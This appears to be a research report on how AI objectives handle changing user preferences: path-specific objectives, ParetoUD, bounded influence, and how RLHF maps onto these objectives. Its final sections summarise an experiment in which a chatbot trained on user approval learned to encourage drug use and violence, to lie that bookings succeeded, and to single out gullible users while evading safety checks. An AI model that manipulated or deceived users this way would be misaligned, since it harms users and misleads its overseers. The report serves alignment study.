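In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the system's incentive to influence users, rather than penalize the influence. They divide the situation into a robust part and a delicate part. Designers can reward the robust part, such as the amount of bandwidth a video uses, in the ordinary way. The delicate part, which might include a user's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

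The system evaluates an action a as if the delicate part, Z, would develop as it would under some default action ā:

value of a = expected total reward if the system takes a and Z takes the values it would have under ā

In a causal diagram, this removes every arrow through which the system's action could affect Z. No path then leads from the action through Z to a reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

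A path-specific objective goes further than natural shifts reward, because it also uses the default preferences to predict what the person will do. A robot with this objective would have no reason to keep the Overcooked player away from the onion, because its calculation would leave out how his new preferences affect his later actions.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

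The agent can respond to such an accident because it repeats the comparison at each decision, starting from the current delicate state. This keeps it from serving preferences the person no longer has, but it can also keep Bob from ever recovering. Suppose he starts out influenced and the default is inaction. Showing the content scores 100 now, and the agent calculates as if he will recover at the next step whatever it does. At the next step he is still influenced, so the agent shows the content again for the same reason, and he never recovers. Under natural shifts reward, which fixes the natural course once at the start, the agent would stop showing the content after one step.

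Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part would develop. Each requires something different from the designer, as does the penalty on induced shifts.

| Method | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Penalty on induced shifts | how preferences produce choices, with enough varied records to learn how preferences change |
| Path-specific objective with a default policy | enough to simulate how preferences would change under that policy |
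| Path-specific objective with a rule for natural change | how preferences tend to change from one step to the next |
| Path-specific objective with preferences held fixed | present preferences, and that they would change little |

Experiments cannot in general measure the quantity the method needs beyond a single step, because it combines the robust effects of one action with the delicate effects of another, and these effects never occur together. The designer has to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. A poor estimate makes the system's predictions less accurate but does not restore the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's own action.

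The researchers tried all three versions in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the site as robust, because they thought a site may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to reshape its readers. They repeated each 2,000-step run 100 times. All three versions slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary training, without meaningfully reducing accuracy or altering the effect on loyalty. The default policy, which recommended articles at random, worked marginally better than the others. The extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping, which moves learners between environments, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommender more accurate.

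Interests still drifted under every version. In this simulation users become more interested in whatever they see, so even a random recommender changes their interests, and an accurate one changes them faster because it shows the same topics repeatedly. The method is safe only if the system is stable, meaning that side effects are usually mild, and this simulation isn't stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They think political preferences might be like this, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the articles a user finds most interesting are also radicalising, a recommender can radicalise that user without any incentive to do so.

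### Preferences after ideal reflection

Privileged reward drops the comparison with a world without the system. It scores everything by one preference state θ*, which the designer treats as authoritative:

U_PR(ξ) = R_{θ*}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ*}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ*}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

θ* can be a state the person is sometimes in, such as natural Bob's. In the idealised form, it is one they might never reach. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral judgements concern how an ideal observer would react, meaning someone who knows every relevant fact and can vividly imagine every experience. Richard Brandt described a more human figure in 1959, who is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm but otherwise normal.

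Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a related idea to AI in 2004. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" refers to the points on which their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his request but satisfies his wish for the diamond.

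The argument for an idealised standard is that people already correct their own preferences in this way. If Alice ordered fast food because she wrongly believed that her diagnosis was a mistake, she would probably agree that her request was a poor guide to what she wanted. Craving, haste and manipulation can distort a request too. Correcting for them could justify Sam's treatment, because he might want it if he were free of the craving, and rule out persuading Nora, because she might still want to study if she had a balanced view of the evidence. Final reward and natural shifts reward each get one of these cases wrong. The system also can't make θ* easier to satisfy, because θ* doesn't depend on what the system does.

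But somebody has to choose the idealisation. A designer might favour natural Bob, who exists before the system acts. In the AI trainer's case, which has the same numbers, the designer might instead favour the energised woman, who exists only after the system has nudged her. Carroll and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the numbers can give both verdicts. If a system might face either case, any such rule will get at least one of them wrong. A description such as "more the person they wished they were" doesn't settle the choice, since natural Bob may wish he were more sceptical of conspiracy theories and influenced Bob may wish he were better at uncovering plots.

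A defender can reply that people who disagree about what to want may still agree on good conditions for deciding. Someone who likes fast food and someone who avoids it can both accept that a false belief about a diagnosis is a bad basis for choosing dinner. The designer could also let users choose the conditions. This reply is persuasive for factual errors and passing moods, but weaker where the choice of conditions already favours one side. That may be true for Bob, because he would have to choose them in one of his two states. The defender can fairly add that every other objective also requires choosing whose preferences count, and that privileged reward at least makes the choice explicit.

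Another objection is that nobody can observe the idealised state or infer it from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't separate Alice's preferences from her biases. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that the ideal itself may be incoherent, because knowing some lives from the inside can make it impossible to know others. A person who has experienced every alternative to village life can't also know what it is like to live in a village without ever having imagined leaving.

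The best reply is to idealise less. To hand over the right box, the system needs to know where the diamond is, not anything about omniscient people. Evans and others have built learning methods that allow for specific failings, such as giving in to temptation. A designer could correct the errors that are well understood and leave the rest alone. A partial correction can be better than none, even if such corrections never produce a true reward function. A danger remains because the system has to estimate θ* from the actual Alice's feedback. If it can affect her answers, the learning may be riggable, even though the system can't change θ* itself.

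Serving θ* can also move the actual person away from it. If the designer privileges Derek's ambitious state, for example, serving it makes him unhappy as a poet. Serving an ideal could have a similar effect. A calm and fully informed Alice might value accurate health warnings, but if her assistant delivered them every hour, the actual Alice could become too anxious to think about her health.

Peter Railton's 1986 account of a person's good suggests an answer. On his view, Alice's good depends on what a fully informed version of her would want the actual Alice to want or pursue in her real circumstances. This adviser would know how the actual Alice reacts to warnings and would not recommend one every hour. The objection therefore applies most strongly to designers who take an ordinary state like Derek's ambition as θ*, or who apply the ideal Alice's own tastes to the actual Alice, who doesn't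 share them. Railton's adviser avoids both errors, but only because she can predict how Alice would respond to everything the assistant might do, which makes her judgement even harder to estimate.

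## Requiring agreement across preferences, and limiting how far they are changed

Privileged reward uses one version of a person to judge everything the system does, and somebody has to choose that version. A designer could avoid the choice by letting the system act only where every version of the person agrees. Carroll and colleagues propose such a rule, ParetoUD ("UD" is short for unambiguous desirability). Other proposals focus on the preference change itself, either on whether the person wanted it or on how far the system has shifted their preferences.

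### ParetoUD

The rule compares policies by the expected total that each preference state gives them. With V_θ(ξ) again standing for the total that θ gives to a whole run, this is

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ V_θ(ξ) ]

A policy is unambiguously desirable if no reachable preference state rates it below inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Inaction always meets this condition, because it ties with itself. On its own, the condition would let the system do nothing even when every self agreed on something better. ParetoUD therefore also requires Pareto efficiency. An unambiguously desirable policy π is acceptable only if there is no other such policy π′ with

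EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) for every θ in Θ, and EU_θ(π′) > EU_θ(π) for at least one θ

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or it can do nothing. While undecided, Taylor would be equally happy with both careers. Once a cook or a teacher, Taylor would rank that career highest. In all three cases, Taylor would rank staying undecided last. The numbers below are illustrative but follow these rankings.

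| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In every row, both careers are better for Taylor than staying stuck, so inaction fails the efficiency condition and the system has to act. Switching from one career to the other would help one of Taylor's selves and hurt another, so both careers are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but Taylor's case is a counterexample. The constraint forbidding all influence would leave Taylor stuck, because either career changes what Taylor prefers.

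ParetoUD gives no basis for choosing between the careers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could borrow methods from social choice theory, which studies collective decisions, to share the gains fairly among the selves. One well-known method multiplies each self's gain over inaction and picks the option with the highest product. The product is 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 for either career and 10 × 7.5 × 7.5 = 562.5 for tossing a coin between them, so the system would toss a coin. Without such a method, the system can break the tie in any way. If its developer had a contract with a cookery school, it could recommend cooking every time without violating the rule.

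Inaction is the only policy that passes for Bob. Each showing of the conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so a policy with any chance of showing it fails the first condition, whichever state Bob starts in. Influenced Bob gives three steps of inaction −300, but the rule requires only that no self does worse than under inaction. Inaction happens to be what natural Bob wants, but if the designers had chosen a feed that already showed conspiracy content as the baseline, influenced Bob could have blocked its removal.

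Like natural shifts reward, ParetoUD leaves both Sam and Nora alone, because their original preferences count against the influence.

### Doing without a common scale

Every inequality in the rule compares two scores from the same self. Multiplying all of influenced Bob's rewards by a thousand, or adding 20 to all of the cheerful self's, therefore doesn't change which policies are accepted. In the flattering message case, ParetoUD selects silence because both selves prefer it, even if the cheerful self scores every option much higher. Selves also gain nothing by exaggerating. Natural Bob, for example, can block the content as effectively with a score of −100 as with −801.

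But a rule that ignores how highly each self scores things overall also ignores how miserable a self is. For the man who drinks too little water, the original reward function gives frightening him a total of 0 over ten days, and inaction −10. Once frightened, he is less satisfied, but he would rate drinking even less as worse. Carroll and colleagues list frightening him as the policy that ParetoUD selects, and they mark it as hard to assess. His anxiety lowers every score he gives in that state, whatever the system does, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each version of him therefore prefers the policy to inaction, even though his daily score falls from −1 to −5.

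### Consent and the veto

Carroll and colleagues modelled unambiguous desirability on a condition from economics called individual rationality, or the participation constraint. An agreement meets this condition if no participant would have been better off staying out. Here the participants are the person's possible selves, and staying out corresponds to the AI system taking no action.

The rule is appealing because it resembles a contract, but the parties to a real contract exist before they sign it and can speak for themselves. Taylor the cook can't do this while Taylor is stuck, so the designer has to use an estimate of that self's reward function in place of consent.

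Requiring every reachable self to agree also gives each one a veto, however extreme or unlikely it is. Suppose that months of bleak conversation could turn Taylor into a recluse who rates staying stuck at 10 and either career at 0. The recluse belongs to Θ because some policy could do this, even though no sensible one would, so neither career is acceptable any longer. A more persuasive system can produce more selves of this kind, so ParetoUD allows it to do less.

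Carroll and colleagues note that an extra self also weakens the efficiency condition. A rival policy can displace the current one only if it does at least as well for every self, including the extra one, so a policy can remain acceptable even when nearly every self would prefer another.

Designers could soften the veto by ignoring very unlikely selves or by allowing each self a small loss. They would then have to choose a probability below which a self can be ignored, or decide how large a loss counts as small for each self. The second decision brings back the problem of a common scale. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. Where it permits only inaction, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all.

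### Approval before and after

A nudge can win people's approval afterwards by changing the values they use to judge it, so Pettigrew looked for a different test. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his answer, people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial.

In Sunstein's examples, Luke's text reminders pass the test because he already wanted to take his heart pills and is glad of the texts afterwards. Ted's cigarette packets also pass, since he already wanted to quit. The warnings about phoning while driving may have saved a life, but they fail because Jonathan liked phoning while driving before he saw them. Mary had no earlier preference between insurance plans, so she approved neither default in advance.

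Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's condition to policies with many steps. It is also stricter, because it requires approval from every reachable self, not only from the person at the start and at the end. Under Pettigrew's condition, the recluse that Taylor might have become therefore has no veto. But Pettigrew's condition also permits lock-in. If Bob starts out influenced and the system shows him conspiracy content throughout, he is still influenced at the end and approves both times. ParetoUD forbids this because natural Bob would object.

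The two proposals also differ in what they count as approval. Pettigrew judges approval by global utility, in which a person gives weight to their other selves. In his adoption example, the future parent values parenthood so highly that adoption has the higher global utility, so the person approves beforehand. They also approve afterwards, unless they then give more than 29/30 of the weight to their earlier self. His proposal therefore permits a nudge towards adoption, while ParetoUD rules it out because the present self would rather stay child-free. Pettigrew's proposal allows far more help, but it needs weights and a common scale, which ParetoUD does not.

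### Preferences about one's own preferences

The man in the water example would probably object to becoming anxious. To let the DR-MDP record this objection directly, Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing reward functions to rate changes from one preference state to another. A reward function could then take the form

R_θ(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

If the man's original function subtracted 15 for the move into the anxious state, he would rate the ten days at −15 instead of 0. That is below the −10 for inaction, so ParetoUD would reject the policy.

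Philosophers and economists call a preference about one's own preferences a second-order preference or meta-preference. Sam may crave opioids and also wish that he didn't. His second-order preference favours treatment even while he refuses it, and that gives an assistant a reason to help him. An assistant has no such reason to talk Nora out of her ambition.

Second-order preferences can also change, and judging that change seems to require third-order preferences, and so on indefinitely. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George, who built a theory of welfare on second-order preferences in 2001, answered that most preference changes are first-order. In their summary, he also held that we can still assess a person's welfare when second-order preferences change, as long as the two levels don't change in tandem.

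George's answer works well for a cigarette advertisement, which can create a craving without convincing anyone that the craving is good to have. It works less well for an assistant that talks to someone every day, because the assistant might change both levels of preference. Nora's assistant might weaken her wish to study and also persuade her that ambition is a kind of vanity. She would then approve of the change by standards that the assistant had also supplied.

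A stable second-order preference doesn't settle which methods of changing a person's preferences are acceptable. Sam's wish to be rid of his craving doesn't entitle his assistant to scare him with invented medical results. Ammann (2024) calls the general question the problem of legitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues cite Ammann on the difficulty of specifying which influence is legitimate, and they designed ParetoUD to avoid having to specify it. But people judge influence partly by its method. They would want to know, for instance, whether Nora heard more than one side, or could tell that her assistant was steering her. A total reward reflects these facts only if they affect the scores given by at least one of the person's selves.

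### Caps on how far preferences move

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* treats preference change as something to govern and not something to eliminate. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole run, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events at the end.
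- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system moves the person's preferences.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase the expected error in factual beliefs that shape preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and others (2022). But a designer imposes these rules whether or not a particular user shares them. For example, the limit on influence could hinder a user who wanted to change quickly.

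To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The preference divergence at time t is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_{π₀}[θ_t] )

where d is some measure of distance between expected preference states. Two caps apply:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B limits the total change, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit its speed. As written, however, δ_max limits how far the person is from the baseline at each step, not how fast they got there. The sum that B limits also counts a change again at every step it lasts. Suppose a preference is a single number that would stay constant under the baseline, with δ_max = 0.3 and B = 5.

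| What the system does | Greatest distance | Sum over 50 steps | Within both caps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a pupil's liking for geometry by 0.01 a lesson for 50 lessons | 0.5 | 12.75 | no |
| Shifts a voter by 0.3 for the ten days before an election, after which the effect wears off | 0.3 | 3 | yes |
| Gives a reader a mild, lasting taste for history | 0.1 | 5 | yes, until the next step |

With these settings, the caps block the patient teacher and allow the propagandist. A cap on the change per step would partly fix this, since the pupil's preferences change by only 0.01 at a time and the voter's by 0.3. But it would also hinder honest information. If Alice learns that her condition is more serious than she thought, her preferences about food may change suddenly, and a system limited to small steps would have to break the news gradually. Kanwal and Tran themselves report that correcting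 students' mistaken theories about learning changes what they want from their education.

The divergence also compares only averages. If a system tossed a coin and then pushed a moderate user hard towards one political party or the other, the expected preference could stay unchanged. The divergence would then be zero, even though the user was certain to end up at an extreme. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing whole probability distributions, so their definition would cover this case.

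Even a better measure of distance could not separate education from manipulation, because a pupil's love of geometry and a gambler's love of roulette can grow by the same amount at the same rate. Kanwal and Tran rely on the choice of baseline to tell them apart, and suggest that an AI used in education could be compared with a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. If a good tutor would have raised the pupil's liking by 0.4, an AI tutor that raises it by 0.5 has a divergence of only 0.1. This is sensible, but the same adjustment would make a gambling app look acceptable if its designers chose a human croupier as the baseline. To rule out the croupier, the designers have to make a judgement about gambling before they can measure anything.

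The other constraints address some problems that a cap can't. Epistemic integrity would stop Nora's assistant from exaggerating how anxious study makes people, though perhaps not from repeating true but one-sided facts. Empowerment counts against letting her application deadline pass, but in favor of treatment for Sam, which would give him more control over his life. Inner coherence and reflective endorsement help less, because Nora could give up her ambition and end up with less inner conflict and no regrets.

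Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch without experiments, and they do not specify the distance measure, the thresholds or the baseline. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence, because protecting someone's agency may then require changing their preferences. The designer must then decide which changes count as improvements.

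### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues argue that no purely formal rule can make that decision. Diana's AI trainer has the same reward numbers as Bob's system. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and the trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she wants no nudges. A nudge energises her, and she then wants nudges even for times when she is tired.

Their argument runs as follows:

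1. Bob's case and Diana's have the same structure. With the labels removed, the states, actions, transitions and rewards are identical.
2. An objective that uses only this structure selects the same behaviour in both cases.
3. The right behaviour differs, because the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.
4. So no such objective selects the right behaviour in both cases.

The objectives compared so far support the second premise. Under initial reward, natural shifts reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves both people alone when Bob starts out natural and Diana starts out tired. Over three steps, influencing both people scores higher under real-time reward, final reward and the realised-self average. A designer who privileged the preferences of natural Bob but energised Diana would be relying on knowledge about conspiracy theories and exercise that the formal description leaves out.

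Carroll and colleagues adopt the third premise only for the sake of argument, and it is open to dispute. Diana may have good reason to stay on the couch, and a trainer that overrides her is being paternalistic. Someone who would leave both her and Bob alone can apply the same rule to both. But to avoid the argument's conclusion in general, they would have to hold that no two cases with matching numbers ever call for different treatment, which is much harder to believe.

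A more serious reply is that the description omits relevant facts. Diana may have installed the trainer herself because she wanted to be pushed, while nobody asked Bob. The conspiracy content may also be false, while the nudge involves no deception. If the designers added these facts to the states or the rewards, the two cases would no longer be identical, and a single objective could treat them differently.

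Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but reply that real descriptions will always be incomplete. Designers would have to foresee every morally relevant fact and get people to express it in their rewards, and they could be sure of success only if they had the correct reward functions, which nobody has. The argument also does not depend on the learned numbers happening to match exactly. Without a common scale, reward functions that differ only in their unit and zero point express the same preferences, so many pairs of cases with different numbers are equivalent.

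The rejoinder is convincing as a claim about the models designers can build, but it doesn't show that right and wrong influence differ in a way no description could capture. If the relevant fact is that Diana asked for the nudges, a designer can record it, and the system will do better with that information. But somebody has to decide that her request counts and how much, and they can't work that out from the numbers alone. This may be manageable for a trainer with one job. Carroll and colleagues are more worried about open-ended systems such as social media feeds, where any choice of content may influence a user's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and no designer can consider every case in advance.

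### Replacing preferences as the target

A more radical response is to stop asking which preferences a system should serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the paper that introduced the DR-MDP.

They object that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A reward function represents the resulting preferences but not the reasons behind them. The standard theory of rational choice covers how an agent should pursue its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, so it can't explain what is wrong with preferences that a system has manipulated. And if alignment means matching someone's preferences, it is unclear what alignment requires once those preferences change or conflict.

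A single number can also misrepresent a choice between values that have no common measure. In the model, stuck Taylor rates both careers at 10, so they are tied, and a slightly longer holiday for teachers would be enough to make teaching the better choice. But people who are stuck often find that such a bonus makes no difference, because they can't compare the two lives. A system that mistook their difficulty for a tie could treat a trivial advantage as decisive.

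Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with normative standards for its social role rather than with preferences. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many systems with different standards, not one system that serves everyone's combined preferences.

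This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently even if their numbers are the same, because a trainer's job includes urging tired people to exercise, within limits, while a news service's job does not include converting readers to conspiracy theories. It also explains why a human tutor seemed a better baseline than doing nothing, since people already have standards for how a tutor may influence a pupil's tastes. Nora's assistant would not meet the standards expected of any careers adviser, however grateful Nora was afterwards.

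The DR-MDP could still be used under this proposal. U(ξ) can depend on the whole history, so a designer could write a role's standards into it. People would agree on U for each kind of system rather than try to derive it from the user's reward functions.

If every stakeholder must accept a standard, a single holdout can block it, much as the recluse blocks help for Taylor. Standards can also shift as people get used to AI systems, so a system might influence the norms that govern it as well as its users' preferences. A general-purpose assistant also has a broad, new role with little settled practice. Most people would agree that a good assistant takes its user's wishes seriously, but they may disagree about which of Alice's wishes it should honor when she asks for the fast food she once told it to refuse.

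## Which of these objectives today's training methods pursue

Developers rarely choose among these objectives explicitly. They collect clicks, ratings or comparisons and train a system to do better on them. Each person who gives feedback has particular preferences at that moment, whether or not anyone records them. The objective the system ends up pursuing depends on who gave the feedback, when they gave it and how many steps of reward the training adds up.

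Carroll and colleagues use these facts to match common training methods to DR-MDP objectives. The matches are informal because few of these methods' designers had changing preferences in mind.

| Training method | Who gives feedback, and when | What training adds up | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender that plans ahead | the user, by clicking or watching, at each step | engagement over many steps | real-time reward |
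| Recommender that picks one item at a time | the user, at each step | engagement with the next item | myopic reward |
| Language model trained on ratings of single replies, if a step is a token | usually a paid annotator, after reading the reply | one reply | final reward |
| The same training, if a step is a whole turn | the same annotator | one reply | myopic reward |
| Language model trained on a rating of every reply in a conversation | the user, after each reply | the whole conversation | real-time reward |
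| Language model trained on one rating per conversation | the user, at the end | the whole conversation | final reward |
| Reward model learned once, then optimised over long simulated conversations | the user, before the simulated conversations | the simulated conversation | initial reward |

### Clicks and ratings

A recommender that plans ahead learns either from records of what users clicked or from simulated users that imitate those records. In both cases, the reward for each step reflects only the user's preferences at that step, even though the developer may have no view on whether earlier, current or later preferences should count.

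Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most recommender systems in use still chose each item without planning ahead, though retraining such systems on long-term metrics can make them act as if they planned ahead.

Language models are harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. In the usual form of RLHF, annotators compare replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on that reward model. The language model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a step, the annotator's opinion may change while reading, and the objective is final reward because the annotator judges the whole reply at the end. If the whole reply is a single step, the objective is myopic reward because training optimizes reward only one step ahead.

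The myopic and final-reward descriptions fit the same procedure, but they differ on whether a reply can score higher by changing its reader's preferences. In the flattering message example, the subdued self rates silence 5 and the message 0. A myopic system judges by the person's preferences before the reply, so it stays silent. Final reward uses the preferences that the reply produces, so it compares the cheerful self's 20 for the message with the subdued self's 5 for silence, and favours the message. An annotator always scores a reply after reading it, which makes final reward the more worrying description and probably the more accurate one.

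The result also depends on how the annotator compares replies. Carroll and colleagues assume that the annotator starts each reply in the same state and scores it from whatever state it leaves them in. But an annotator who reads both replies before scoring either judges both from the same state. The cheerful self then prefers silence to flattery by 25 to 20. Side-by-side comparison can therefore remove the advantage a reply gains merely by putting the annotator in a generous mood, but not the advantage it gains by persuading them to adopt a standard that favors it. A thumbs-up on a single reply removes neither advantage.

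Annotators are usually not the people the system will later serve. In that case, training gives the system an incentive to influence annotators, and users are affected only because the system treats them the same way. When users provide the ratings themselves, the incentive is to influence the users.

A developer could approximate real-time reward by collecting a rating from the user after every reply and training the model to maximise the total over the conversation. Using one rating at the end instead would approximate final reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the first method was possible but, as far as they knew, not common practice. The form of the question may also matter, since Kanwal and Tran report that people express different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

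Training on simulated conversations optimises for initial reward when the estimate of the user's preferences stays fixed, as it did for Charlie's therapy chatbot. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, leads to the same objective if the person's preferences don't change while they demonstrate what they want.

### When the feedback is a mixture

The matches in the table hold only under three assumptions. The system must observe enough about a person to tell which preference state they are in. People in the same situation and preference state must respond to the system's actions in the same way, so that what it learns from one person carries over to another. And training must cover the situations and preference states the system will encounter in use.

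Real training does not fully meet any of the three objectives. A reward model may combine the judgements of hundreds of annotators, some tired and some fresh, with no record of who was which. Carroll and colleagues treat the result as a form of privileged reward, in which the privileged preferences are an accidental blend that may not belong to anyone. In this report's terms, it resembles a fixed-weight average, except that nobody chose the weights.

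Suppose a developer asks many people like Bob to choose between conspiracy content and nothing, without recording their states, and 60 per cent of the answers come from influenced people. Under the Boltzmann formula, the pooled answers give the content a reward about 0.4 higher than showing nothing (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The system then shows the content to everyone, including people in their natural state. The developer recorded only which option people chose, so the data don't include the numbers that made Bob's case difficult, such as his −100.

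Within one round of training, the system can't alter this blend. But if the developer then collects new answers from the system's users, all of them will have seen the content and will favour it. If 60 per cent of the original answers had come from people in their natural state, the system would not have shown the content, everyone would have returned to that state, and all the new answers would have been against it. Retraining can therefore turn a small imbalance in the original answers into a lasting one, even though no round of training rewards the system for changing anyone's preferences.

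The blend can give odd results even when nobody's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and others that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines different people's preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. RLHF combines one person's preference states the same way if the reward model can't distinguish them. Suppose Alice's answers come from three evenings when she craves fast food and two when she is thinking about her health.

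| | Ranking | Burger | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three evenings of craving | burger, pasta, salad | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two health-conscious evenings | pasta, salad, burger | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Pasta wins, but the burger would have beaten it by three evenings to two if the developer had never asked about salad. The dinner the assistant learns to favour therefore depends on whether the developer asked about a dish that Alice never ranks first.

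Carroll and colleagues conclude that their neat matches between methods and objectives probably make current methods look better than they are, since an arbitrary blend is unlikely to be a good compromise between a person's selves at different times. That seems right, though a blend can also weaken the incentive to manipulate. If a trick works on one annotator in fifty and the model can't tell which one, using it on everybody will usually lose more approval than it gains.

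### Training a chatbot on simulated users

This protection disappears when the model can recognise the one person in fifty. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

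The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In every round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and trained the chatbot on both. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Conversations lasted one or two turns, so the objective was close to myopic reward or to real-time reward with a very short horizon.

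| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | to encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | not hearing that the booking tool had failed | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | in later replies, the user's pleasure at having tried it | to leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
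| Political questions | agreement with the user | to agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all the situations. Results were similar with three Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot could see a short description of each user. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour with those users and to give the others appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't call the gameable users gullible.

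A hypothetical example shows why the rarity of gameable users gives so little protection. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Cautions everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8.02 |

A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would caution everyone. One that can tell users apart gains another 0.1 by encouraging the few who like encouragement. The average barely moves, so a developer who watched only the average would see a slightly more popular product. This targeting depends on reading a person's state from context, an ability that Carroll and colleagues assume in order to make their matches exact and that developers want for personalisation.

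Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another language model to veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but none of the four versions was reliably best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about its success, but the chatbot learned to raise doubts about the trip instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), which was harder for the vetoing model to recognise as harmful.

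Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice.

These experiments show that the incentive can produce such behaviour with a fairly simple training method. They don't show how often real users would reward it, because language models supplied the ratings. Some settings were also contrived, since the booking tool always failed and users who took the risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users with similar reactions would be enough, which the 2 per cent result supports. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF taught language models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

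Most of what the chatbot learned did not change users' preferences. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users wanted the same ticket throughout but believed something false about it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what people value. The risky-action setting comes closest to preference change, because the advice led users to an experience that altered their later ratings. The researchers also trained over as many as ten steps, which in theory should produce more influence, and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment is little guide to what a better long-horizon method would do.

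### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

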